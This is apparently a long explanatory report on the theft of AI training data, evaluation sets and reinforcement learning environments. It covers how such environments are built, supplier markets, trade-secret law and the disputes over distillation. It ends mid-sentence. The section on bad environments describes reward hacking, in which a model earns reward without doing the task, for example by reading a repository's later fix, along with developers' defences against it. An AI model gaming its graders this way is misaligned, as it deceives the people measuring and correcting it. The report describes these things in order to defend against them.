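# Theft of AI Training Data, Evaluation Data and Reinforcement Learning Environments

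## What training data, evaluation data and reinforcement learning environments are

Training data is the material an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, such as web pages, computer code, worked examples and exercises with answers. Evaluation data is the test questions, answer keys and scoring code that developers use to measure a model's performance. They have to keep it out of training for the scores to be meaningful. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated setting, such as a replica of a spreadsheet program, where a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude depend on all of this material. Their developers buy much of it from outside companies, so several firms may hold the same dataset. Rivals, criminals and states also have reasons to want copies. In March 2026, Mercor, one of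 the largest suppliers, suffered a breach.

### From raw text to a working model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, change slightly after each batch of predictions. Reflection AI, a start-up that publishes the weights of its models, trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Of these, 13.7 trillion were unique, because the company used the code and scientific text more than twice on average. About 40 per cent of the mixture was web text, 35 per cent was code, and most of the rest was science and mathematics.

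After pre-training, a model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training is the work done to fix this. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples such as a question with a good answer or the full record of a problem being solved. The company Reflection kept this phase short and used it to settle the format of replies and tool calls. The examples came from an earlier version of its own model.

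In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task without being shown what to do, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make whatever led to a high score more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. Beam went through more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 processors. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and about 2 per cent took more than an hour. Reinforcement learning matters a good deal commercially. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, says that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a pre-trained base and attributes the whole difference between them to post-training.

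During the RL run, Reflection repeatedly scored Beam on a fixed suite of tests whose tasks it had excluded from the RL data. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Beam solved 35 per cent of tasks in a single attempt when the run was 79 per cent complete, and 41 per cent at the end. If Beam had trained on those tasks, it might have improved by memorising them. To prevent this, Reflection compared incoming training samples with evaluation items by the overlap of their seven-character sequences and dropped any sample with an overlap of 80 per cent or more. The filter can miss paraphrases and translations, according to the report.

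### The parts of an environment

Barber and Denain distinguish the environment from the task in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, drawing on calls and written answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. The environment is the set of actions open to the model, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents, plus the surroundings they act on, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. A task is a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that decides whether the model met it. One spreadsheet clone can have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. People in the industry use both words loosely. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody prefers to divide the product into worlds, apps and tasks.

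An environment is stored mostly as a folder of files and a container image, a saved copy of a small computer system that can run on any server with the right software. Reflection's folder for an office task holds an instruction written as if by a manager, two to five reference documents, a finished deliverable of the expected standard, a scoring rubric and the image. The model gets the instruction, the documents and a set of tools, but it cannot see the finished deliverable or the rubric.

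Some tasks also need a simulated application. Barber and Denain describe a clone of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and filters, where the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The model receives a structured description of each page and responds with clicks and typed text, and the grader checks the final answer. In every setting, the result is a number called the reward, which in many environments can only be 0 or 1.

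### A bug fix, from repository to reward

Mathematics and code came first because their answers are easy to check. Code has the further advantage that programmers leave detailed records. Suppose a company's billing software rounds refunds the wrong way. After a customer complains, an engineer fixes the function and adds two tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The repository, which stores every past version of the code, now contains nearly everything needed to build an environment.

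The builder restores the repository to the version just before the repair. *SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training software agents, represents such a task as (*R*, *b*, *d*, *U*): the repository *R*, the saved version *b* from which the model starts, a description *d* of the problem, and the tests *U* that a correct fix must pass. Here *d* is the customer's complaint, without any hint of the solution, and *U* contains the engineer's two tests, along with older tests that already passed and must not break.

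Old code often does not run on a new machine. To get it running, Reflection uses AI agents that read the list of other software the code depends on, install that software, write the program that will run the tests, and retry until everything works. The environment is then checked to make sure that the new tests fail on the old code and pass once the engineer's fix is applied. If either condition is not met, the environment is useless for training.

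Now the model goes to work. In the set-up that the start-up Prime Intellect describes in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), it can run shell commands and edit files, and it has at most 200 turns. It reads the complaint, searches for the refund function, perhaps writes a short script that reproduces the fault, changes a line or two and submits. The grader runs the tests, and the rule is short:

*r* = 1 if every required test in *U* passes; otherwise *r* = 0.

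A patch that mends the rounding but breaks the tax calculation earns nothing.

A single score of 0 or 1 provides very little information, so the training software has the model try the same task many times and compares the results. If 9 out of 64 attempts fixed the refunds, the software adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to do what it did in those 9 and less likely to do what it did in the other 55. It then repeats the process on the next task, in another repository.

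Developers can produce environments of this kind in bulk. The Chinese developer Z.ai reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that its automated pipeline built more than 10,000 from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Reflection also makes coding tasks that don't start from a bug. An agent removes a working feature and its tests from a code base, and the model has to restore the feature.

### Slides, where no test can run

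A slide deck cannot be tested by running it, as code can. In an example from ChinaTalk, a developer that wants its model to make better slides may ask a supplier for a clone of PowerPoint and a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring the slides. The supplier hires people who make slides for a living, such as management consultants and designers, to write the rubric or grade sample decks.

Reflection says it grades its office tasks with rubrics. Each rubric breaks the job into small criteria that a grader can check one at a time, and weights each by how much it would matter to a professional. Some criteria subtract points. For a slide deck on last quarter's refunds, a rubric might give five points for the correct total and two for a readable chart, and take four away for an invented source. A second AI model opens the files, checks calculations against the source documents and scores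 each criterion separately. A submission earns 1 if its combined score reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise.

The expensive part therefore differs between the two environments. According to ChinaTalk, the supplier of the slide environment contributes the clone and its own network of experts. For the coding environment, the supplier contributes the data, and suppliers spend heavily on buying companies' private repositories that still contain the bugs and their fixes.

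### Why many environments are bad

Among the people Barber and Denain consulted, the most common top priority was a grader that resists reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task. In the refund example, the model could look up the engineer's repair if a careless builder left the repository's later history in place. Reflection removes that history, tests each patch in a separate container so that tampering with the original one has no effect, and has another model check every passing patch for signs of cheating. For command-line tasks, it gave an adversarial agent a catalogue of known hacks and discarded every task the agent managed to hack.

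A grader can also be wrong even when no cheating is involved. Reflection found that AI judges graded physics answers inconsistently when the question didn't specify units or precision. If the reference answer was 3.5 metres per second, a judge might sometimes accept 351 centimetres per second and sometimes reject it. The same correct reasoning would then be rewarded in some cases and penalised in others, which adds noise to training. Reflection rewrote such questions so that each had only one correct answer.

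A task's difficulty has to suit the model. If all attempts fail, or all succeed, comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's contacts wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These criteria are related, because at a pass rate of 2 per cent, 64 independent attempts have about a 73 per cent chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), and 128 attempts have about a 92 per cent chance. At one success in a thousand, the chance for 64 attempts drops to 6 per cent, and nearly all the computing on that task is wasted.

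Tasks also become less useful for training as a model improves. One interviewee would discard a task once the model solves it around 70 per cent of the time. Beam reliably solved roughly 10 per cent of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and roughly 70 per cent by the end. An environment therefore suits a particular model at a particular stage, which limits how long any copy of it stays useful.

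Variety in subject and difficulty also matters, so that tasks a model cannot solve at first become solvable after some training. Reflection developed taxonomies of subject matter, task properties and instruction style for its command-line tasks, and used the resulting labels to remove near-duplicates.

Few candidate tasks meet all of these demands. Reflection started with several million RL tasks from open sources, suppliers and its own pipelines, and kept nearly one million. Its synthetic office tasks had already passed one quality check, but a vote by a different family of models kept only about 42 per cent of them. A researcher quoted by Barber and Denain complained of buggy website clones hastily generated with AI. Their sources mostly blamed supervision, and said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Bad tasks also waste money on computing. Mechanize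 estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on computing for each task during RL, more than most tasks cost to buy.

### The suppliers and their contractors

Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's sources, and an unusually complex software task can reach $20,000. A plain website replica costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack may cost $300,000. Suppliers charge four or five times as much for exclusivity, a contract term that bars them from selling the same item to anyone else.

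Specialist start-ups build some of these products. Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake AI, older data suppliers that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now build them too. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter distinguishes Scale AI slightly from these firms because its core business is general labelling and only some of its units specialise in expert knowledge. He argues that the expert-data firms sell their ability to recruit very good people and turn their work into something a model can train on.

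Mercor began as a recruiting platform, and recruitment is still central to how it works. The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* describes applicants being interviewed by an AI avatar before Mercor matches them with a client. When OpenAI wanted winners of the Mathematical Olympiad, Mercor hired 25 in a day. Contractors, many of whom have doctorates, law degrees or Wall Street experience, earned up to $200 an hour in late 2025. They judge models' answers and write tasks, reference solutions and rubrics. Quality control may include having a second expert solve a task blind to confirm that it can be solved. Managers also have to check that contractors aren't using a chatbot to do the work.

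Suppliers also buy raw material. 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) describes an email from Mercor offering the founder of the start-up Warmly up to $300,000 for the company's internal chats, code records, documents and meeting transcripts. The email came eight days after Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot. Suppliers make evaluation data as well. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI agents on tax work in 50 environments containing 1,789 files.

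The firms have grown quickly, although most of the numbers come from founders, unnamed sources or estimates. The valuations below come from NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). The figures for Handshake AI and micro1, another recruiter of experts, come from Inc. Russia, which repeats TechCrunch's reporting.

| Supplier | Reported size | Basis |
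|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | about $29 billion valuation | Meta's purchase of 49 per cent, June 2025 (NDTV) |
| Surge AI | about $24 billion valuation | Forbes estimate (NDTV) |
| Mercor | $20 billion valuation; $3 billion gross annualised revenue | Funding round and chief executive's statement, November 2026 (NDTV) |
| Handshake AI | over $1 billion gross annualised revenue | Press report, August 2026 (Inc. Russia) |
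| micro1 | $500 million gross annualised revenue | Unnamed source, August 2026 (Inc. Russia) |
| AfterQuery | $100 million annual recurring revenue | Press report (ChinaTalk) |

Mercor's revenue is a gross figure, and most of it goes to contractors. In the summer of 2026, Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, put the contractors' share of billings at 60 to 70 per cent and their total daily payout at more than $4 million, up from about $1.5 million in late 2025. Mercor had about 400 full-time employees. It also depends on a narrow group of customers. Companies that build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, supplied about 91 per cent of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document reported by The Information and summarised in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

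AI developers pay attention to who owns their data suppliers. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took their business elsewhere, much of it to Mercor and Surge AI. Developers are also building more environments in-house, partly to avoid paying the supplier's margin and partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

### Who holds a copy

The consultant who writes the rubric for the slide task sees the task, the supplier's instructions for writing the rubric, and probably a batch of similar tasks. The supplier holds finished tasks, drafts, reference answers and rubrics for many customers. Mercor says it has more than 100 customers. If the contract isn't exclusive, the supplier has a strong incentive to keep the item and resell it. Inc. Russia reports that micro1's gross margin on ready-made data of this kind is 80 to 90 per cent.

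Training then spreads the material across servers, which may belong to another party. Prime Intellect's registry holds over 20,000 container images with code repositories already installed. According to a guide by adithyask on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 parallel environments on Alibaba Cloud. Parts of a task can leak even if it stays on a developer's own machines. Reflection's web-search tasks used an outside search provider, which would have received the model's queries.

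The developer has the tasks it bought, the tasks it made, and its evaluation data. For the duplicate check described earlier, Reflection registered training and evaluation samples in one shared collection, which is sensible engineering but also puts a lot of data in one place. Rollout logs are another partial copy, since each one records the model's work on a task.

Developers bring in outside testers shortly before release. Reflection had Beam examined by Gray Swan, which tests models' resistance to manipulation, and by Irregular, which ran a cyber evaluation. A tester that writes its own questions and attacks holds evaluation data that the developer may not have in full. If it tests models for several developers, its files are relevant to all of them.

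## What counts as capability theft

Many people handle a task like the slide exercise, and any of them could copy it for a purpose its owner never agreed to. Capability theft means taking, without permission, something that lets the taker build or improve a model's abilities for less than it would cost to develop them.

Permission covers purpose as well as access. A consultant may be allowed to open the slide task to write its rubric but not to send the file to another developer. Permission must also come from someone entitled to give it. Taking material in breach of the owner's terms is unauthorised in this sense even if no court would call it unlawful, so the definition is wider than theft in criminal law.

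A theft transfers ability when the copy saves the thief some of the work of developing a skill in a model. Stealing a data supplier's payroll gives the thief nothing to train a model on. A thief who copies the slide task gets the instruction, the source documents, the finished deck and the rubric, and can train a model on them without hiring a consultant. The saving may be modest, because the thief must still pay for computing, which usually costs more than the task. A container image that won't start, or a task that the thief's model already solves every time, saves no work.

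### How it differs from related acts

Copying model weights is the most complete form of capability theft, because the thief gets a finished model and needs only computers to run it. A thief who copies data also needs a base model, a training system and people who can run both. A researcher can take method secrets, such as the order in which a developer introduces tasks during training, to a new job without copying any files. These secrets are hard to separate from the general skill that any employer may hire.

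Buying a dataset transfers the same capability as stealing it, but with the seller's consent. A rival that builds its own clone of PowerPoint and pays designers to write rubrics may end up with a nearly identical environment without taking anything. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training material so that the model learns something false or harmful, which doesn't require taking anything. Theft of personal data, such as contractors' identity documents, harms the people in the records but doesn't make a model better at making slides. An intruder can take both personal records and environments, so the total size of a leak is a poor measure of how much capability was stolen.

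| Act | What the taker gets | What the taker must still supply | The owner's copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying training data or environments | Examples, tasks, graders | Base model, computing, training staff | Intact, but no longer secret |
| Copying evaluation data | Questions, answer keys, scoring code | The same, to train on them | Intact, but a poor test of any model that trained on it |
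| Copying weights | A finished model | Computers to run it | Intact |
| Learning method secrets | Know-how | Data, computing, staff | Intact, with nothing visibly missing |
| Distillation | A model's answers, reasoning or scores | Prompts, a model to train, computing | Model unchanged; the owner may have sold the answers |
| Data poisoning | Nothing | Not applicable | Altered |

### The trade-secret test

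US law has no offence of capability theft, and the closest fit for a stolen dataset is trade-secret law. Dataset owners can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. To be a trade secret, information must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026, *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*).

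The owner must then show misappropriation, which usually means that someone acquired the secret by improper means or used it in breach of a duty. Under the Act, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful.

Value from secrecy is easier to show for some datasets than for others. If the billing software in the previous section's refund environment is in a private repository that a supplier bought, outsiders can't see the bug or its repair. If the repository is public, everyone can see both, and a rival could rebuild the environment with an automated pipeline like Z.ai's. The owner then has a better argument for protecting the whole collection than the single environment. Reflection discarded most of its candidate tasks, and the public doesn't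 know which ones were worth keeping. According to Dinneen and Vagle, a compilation of public facts can be a trade secret as long as its value comes from its secrecy. Evaluation data meets this requirement most easily, because an evaluation measures very little once everyone has seen the answer key.

For a dataset, reasonable measures would include limits on who can open the files, logs of who did, and confidentiality agreements with contractors and customers. A supplier can sell one environment to five developers and still have a trade secret if all five have promised to keep it confidential. A supplier that shares the environment without an express promise of confidentiality may lose that protection.

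A hacker who copies the files or a rival who bribes a contractor is clearly using improper means. The case is harder when a developer buys the files from a middleman. Under the Act, that developer is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained them by improper means.

A dataset owner faces two further difficulties, which Dinneen and Vagle raise about business information generally. First, a plaintiff has to identify the secret precisely, so a list of particular tasks and rubrics might succeed where a claim to "our training data" would fail. Second, once a model has trained on the material, the secret is in the weights and cannot be deleted like a file. A judge could order the whole model destroyed, but Dinneen and Vagle think this unlikely because it would be disproportionate. The judge could instead order the defendant to pay royalties.

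Trade-secret law and the definition of capability theft only partly overlap. A supplier's price list can be a trade secret, but training on it would not make a model more capable. If the owner of a reinforcement learning environment fails to protect it, the environment can lose its trade-secret status and still improve a model's abilities considerably.

### Distillation, the nearest neighbour

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers who distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms, often through disguised accounts.

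The most detailed accusation by a company came in February 2026 from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

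DeepSeek's share was less than 1 per cent of the total, but it is the most relevant to reinforcement learning environments. Some of its prompts were rubric-based grading tasks, which made Claude the grader in DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Others had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which turns the answer into a worked example. Anthropic also said that distillers can use a model to generate tens of thousands of new tasks. A distiller can therefore obtain both tasks and scores, which environment suppliers sell.

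Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns with high confidence through internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. In the same post, it argued for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its later model Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI also reported stopping an attempt to obtain the reasoning that its models keep hidden from users, and it traced part of that attempt to people connected with Moonshot. Anthropic later reported further attacks by seven China-based laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

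The US government made the same accusation in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a White House memorandum by the science adviser Michael Kratsios described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run mainly from China. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would have the government list the firms responsible and would let the president sanction them. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

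On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). They called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development (CNN, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*), which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

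Scale is weak evidence for that conclusion. It shows that the companies wanted the outputs badly, but measuring how much their models improved would require comparing models trained with and without those outputs. Even a Just Security article that favours sanctions had noted in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. Development costs don't settle the matter either. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* contrasts a reported $2 billion for developing GPT-5 with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, but the $6 million covers only the computing for training.

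China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory a day later. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, since American companies' own technical reports describe extensive distillation of Chinese models. This reply is somewhat persuasive against objections to distillation itself, but less so against the complaint about fraudulent accounts, because Chinese developers share their open models freely and Anthropic had refused access. On that complaint, the ministry answered that the geographic restrictions in American user agreements are themselves unfair.

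In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The review found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They published their method, unlike operations that hide behind thousands of false accounts. But OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to build competing systems, and Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use ends and organised collection begins.

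According to Reuters, a US official also said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight model company on the Entity List, its register of firms subject to export restrictions, for distillation.

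Many critics reply that the accusers built their models on other people's work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* cites the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books. OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent.

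By the definition used here, the critics have a point about the books, because pirated books are taken without permission and their text improves a model for far less than it would cost to commission. If fair use covers a particular copy, the law permits it even though the author didn't. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that unauthorised copying is theft only when the copied material is its own, but it doesn't give MiniMax or DeepSeek permission to use Claude.

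### Hard cases

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI, working with the supplier Handshake AI, was asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. Each submission paired a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the file the contractor produced in response (Abdullahi, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*). OpenAI wanted a human baseline to measure its models against. It told contractors to remove confidential and personal information, directed them to a ChatGPT tool for doing so, and accepted realistic invented examples. The intellectual property lawyer Evan Brown told Wired that OpenAI was trusting contractors "to decide what is and isn't confidential".

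Suppose a contractor uploads a former employer's financial model with the names removed. The employer hasn't agreed, and the contractor can't agree on its behalf. The file also has the two parts that an office task needs, an instruction and a finished deliverable, so a developer could train on it as well as test with it. Both conditions hold, although one spreadsheet transfers very little capability. The contractor took the file, and whether the developer shares the blame depends on what it knew. Its written instruction to remove secrets helps its defence, but a developer that asks thousands of people for genuine work files has reason to expect that some will contain secrets.

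A former contractor might take no files but rebuild a slide rubric from memory for a new employer. Trade secrets are protected whether or not they are written down, so working from memory is no defence. The difficulty is separating the old client's rubric from the contractor's general skill. Any experienced consultant knows that a chart needs a readable axis and that an invented source is a serious fault. A list of 30 criteria with the same weights and pass mark belongs to the old client, but the new employer may pay the contractor to use their own skill to write a fresh rubric, even if it also penalises invented sources.

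An owner who lets anyone with the link open a document would struggle to show in court that they took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Proskauer's *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* gives a similar warning about generative AI tools, where failures in handling can cause a company to lose its trade-secret protection. But the owner's carelessness doesn't give others permission to use the document. A rival's employee who gets the link from a contractor and sees "confidential" at the top of the page knows that the owner hasn't agreed, and copying the labelling instructions for training is capability theft even if a court would rule that they weren't a trade secret. Someone who finds an unmarked page through a search engine doesn't know this, so it is fairer to call that case an exposure.

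When a supplier sells a near copy, whether the sale is theft depends mostly on the contract. Under an ordinary non-exclusive contract, the supplier may change the company name and amounts in the refund environment and sell it to a second developer, whose purchase is lawful. An exclusivity clause restricts only what its wording covers, and a ban on reselling "the environment" may not cover a new one that teaches the same skill. If the near copy includes the first developer's own instructions or rubric, the supplier has sold material it had no right to sell. If the second developer bought it in good faith, the supplier is responsible for the taking.

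In the last case, which Anthropic described, a developer uses a rival's model as a grader in violation of the rival's terms of use. The definition covers this case because ability transfers to the developer without permission. For slides and other work that no test can check, the grader is among the hardest parts of an environment to build, and the developer gets one by submitting rubrics and answers. Its use of fraudulent accounts leaves no doubt that it knew it lacked permission.

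Trade-secret law fits less well. Beck Reed Riden asks whether the material a distiller extracts can be a secret. It is doubtful that a score the model would return to any paying customer qualifies. Hidden reasoning, such as the kind OpenAI says it protects, is more likely to. The defendant could argue that its queries were reverse engineering, while the owner could argue that the false accounts were misrepresentation.

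If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had produced one score, they would have graded about 0.15 per cent of a training run as large as Beam's. They would have been more useful as examples for training a cheaper grader, which DeepSeek could then have run on its own computers as often as it liked.

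## What a rival gains by training on copied data or environments

A developer that copies another company's tasks gains from them only if they improve its own model and would have cost more to get any other way. The argument that this kind of theft transfers a serious amount of capability has four steps:

1. Much of the improvement from one release to the next comes from post-training material, without a new pre-training run.
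2. Tasks made for one developer's model also improve other developers' models.
3. Tasks are expensive to make and test, so a copy saves money, time and computing.
4. The thief has enough computing to train on the copy.

How much a copy is worth depends on what the thief took, how old the material is and how good the thief's own model already is.

### Where the gains between releases come from

OpenAI is the usual example of progress through post-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from post-training, particularly from using more compute for reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk makes the same claim about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Both accounts come from outside OpenAI.

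Reflection measured a sevenfold improvement in its model Beam on competitive programming problems during reinforcement learning, with no new pre-training. But Beam was trained on those problems, so this overstates how much it improved at programming in general.

Some developers have relied less on post-training. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pre-training runs, and they estimate that Google used less than 5 per cent as much computing to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pre-train it. Someone who stole Google's post-training tasks at that time would have got less of what made its model good than someone who stole OpenAI's.

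A post-training run also depends on computing and a training method. Kourabi and Patel credit the growth in computing as much as the tasks, so their account doesn't show how much the tasks contributed on their own.

### Tests on other companies' models

Mercor has published three tests in which training on its tasks improved other companies' models. The largest appears in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), a guide Mercor wrote with the team behind SkyRL, an open-source training program from Berkeley. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open Alibaba model with 397 billion weights, on 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents and its own chat and email.

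Mercor then tested the model on APEX-Agents, its own set of 480 tasks of the same kind, which shared no prompts or simulated companies with the training set. The model solved 16.11 per cent of the test tasks at the first attempt before training and 27.29 per cent afterwards, an increase of about 54 tasks.

Mercor calls the training tasks off-the-shelf, so it presumably didn't write them for Qwen. Mercor ships each simulated company as a single container image, which makes the tasks easy to move.

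The two earlier tests used models from Z.ai. In the first, the start-up Applied Compute trained GLM-4.6 on 874 Mercor tasks in a single pass (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026, *Expert data drives model performance*). The share of APEX-Agents tasks that the model solved at the first attempt nearly doubled from 3.8 per cent, and its corporate law score tripled. A month later, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported that training on almost 2,000 tasks had lifted GLM-4.7 from 17th to 4th place on Mercor's leaderboard.

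In one of the January examples, the model had to check whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. Before training, it assumed that the payments matched the ownership stakes and reported that the company was in substantial compliance. After training, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the sums with a script and found that one shareholder had received too much in two separate years.

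These results need some caution because Mercor sells the tasks, wrote the test and took part in all three experiments. It released the trained Qwen model and the records of its test attempts, so outsiders can check the scores, but they would need the 1,928 tasks to repeat the training. The guide reports no run on the same number of cheap or machine-made tasks, so it can't show how much of the gain required expert work. Every run used the same data, so the experiments don't directly test Mercor's conclusion that the data mattered more than the algorithm. Mercor bases that conclusion on the best change of algorithm adding 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12, but the larger figure also includes the effect of the computing and the method.

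To check whether the model had merely learned the quirks of the original set-up, Mercor repeated the test with OpenCode, which gives the model a different set of tools. Most of the gain remained. Both Qwen models that Mercor trained also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of command-line work, but didn't change measurably on two tests of academic questions.

Surge AI ran a similar experiment, training a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights on its own environments. First-attempt success rose by 17.3 percentage points on tasks that Surge had held back from its own collection, and by 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three public tests that it had not used in training. The public tests better indicate a copy's value, because a thief wants a model that works outside the copied environment.

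The best-known claim about Chinese models also involves Surge. Kourabi and Patel believe that it sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They do not compare versions of either model trained with and without the environments. GLM-4.6 scored 3.8 per cent on APEX-Agents before Applied Compute trained it, so even if Surge's environments helped it a great deal with coding or slides, it was still weak at long assignments in consulting, banking and law.

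Companies that don't sell tasks provide less direct evidence. Reflection trained Beam partly on tasks from open sources and suppliers, which suggests it found other people's tasks useful. Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year on American data, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), although that sum covers much more than environments.

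### When the tasks are too hard

Developers choose tasks to suit a particular model, so a rival with a weaker model may find most of a stolen set impossible. Surge had this problem with its own tasks. Given four attempts at each task, the 122-billion-weight model earned any reward on only 16.8 per cent of them, and a smaller Qwen model with 35 billion weights did so on 2.4 per cent. Neither model could learn anything from the tasks on which it earned no reward.

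Surge solved this in two ways. It first trained the larger model on worked examples, which made more of the tasks solvable. It also replaced the pass-or-fail reward with partial credit, so an attempt meeting 8 of 10 criteria scored 0.8. The share of tasks that produced some reward then rose from 16.8 to 82.7 per cent.

A thief could do the same with a grader that checks each criterion separately, as Surge's does. If the copied grader returns only 0 or 1, the thief would have to rewrite it. Difficulty therefore makes a copy less valuable, but not worthless.

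### Copying tasks that already work

A copy can save the thief a lot of trial and error. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products are good, a practice the newsletter calls piggybacking. A thief who takes tasks that a developer has already tested gets the same benefit.

Mercor's guide shows how much work testing can involve. Before training, the team read records of failed attempts to find out which failures the model had caused. The PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and the PDF reader scrambled multi-column tables. Repairing this software, without any training, raised the 35-billion-weight model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 per cent. Mercor estimates that this gain was roughly equal to the gain from one pass through the training tasks.

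The team then tried to train a model on just 32 tasks, to see whether it could learn them at all. The tasks that the team graded by comparing files before and after the attempt were much harder to learn because of the program that compared the files. Once the team replaced that program, the model could learn from them. A thief who copied the tasks from the developer after these repairs would not have to find the same faults, unlike one who copied them from the supplier beforehand.

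ChinaTalk supports the piggybacking argument by citing a study that found rollouts take more than 70 per cent of the time in reinforcement learning. The study is probably *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which gives the same figure. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model, on mathematics problems and varied the maximum length of its answers. Once answers could run to more than 8,000 tokens, writing them took over 70 per cent of the training time.

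Other measurements vary a good deal:

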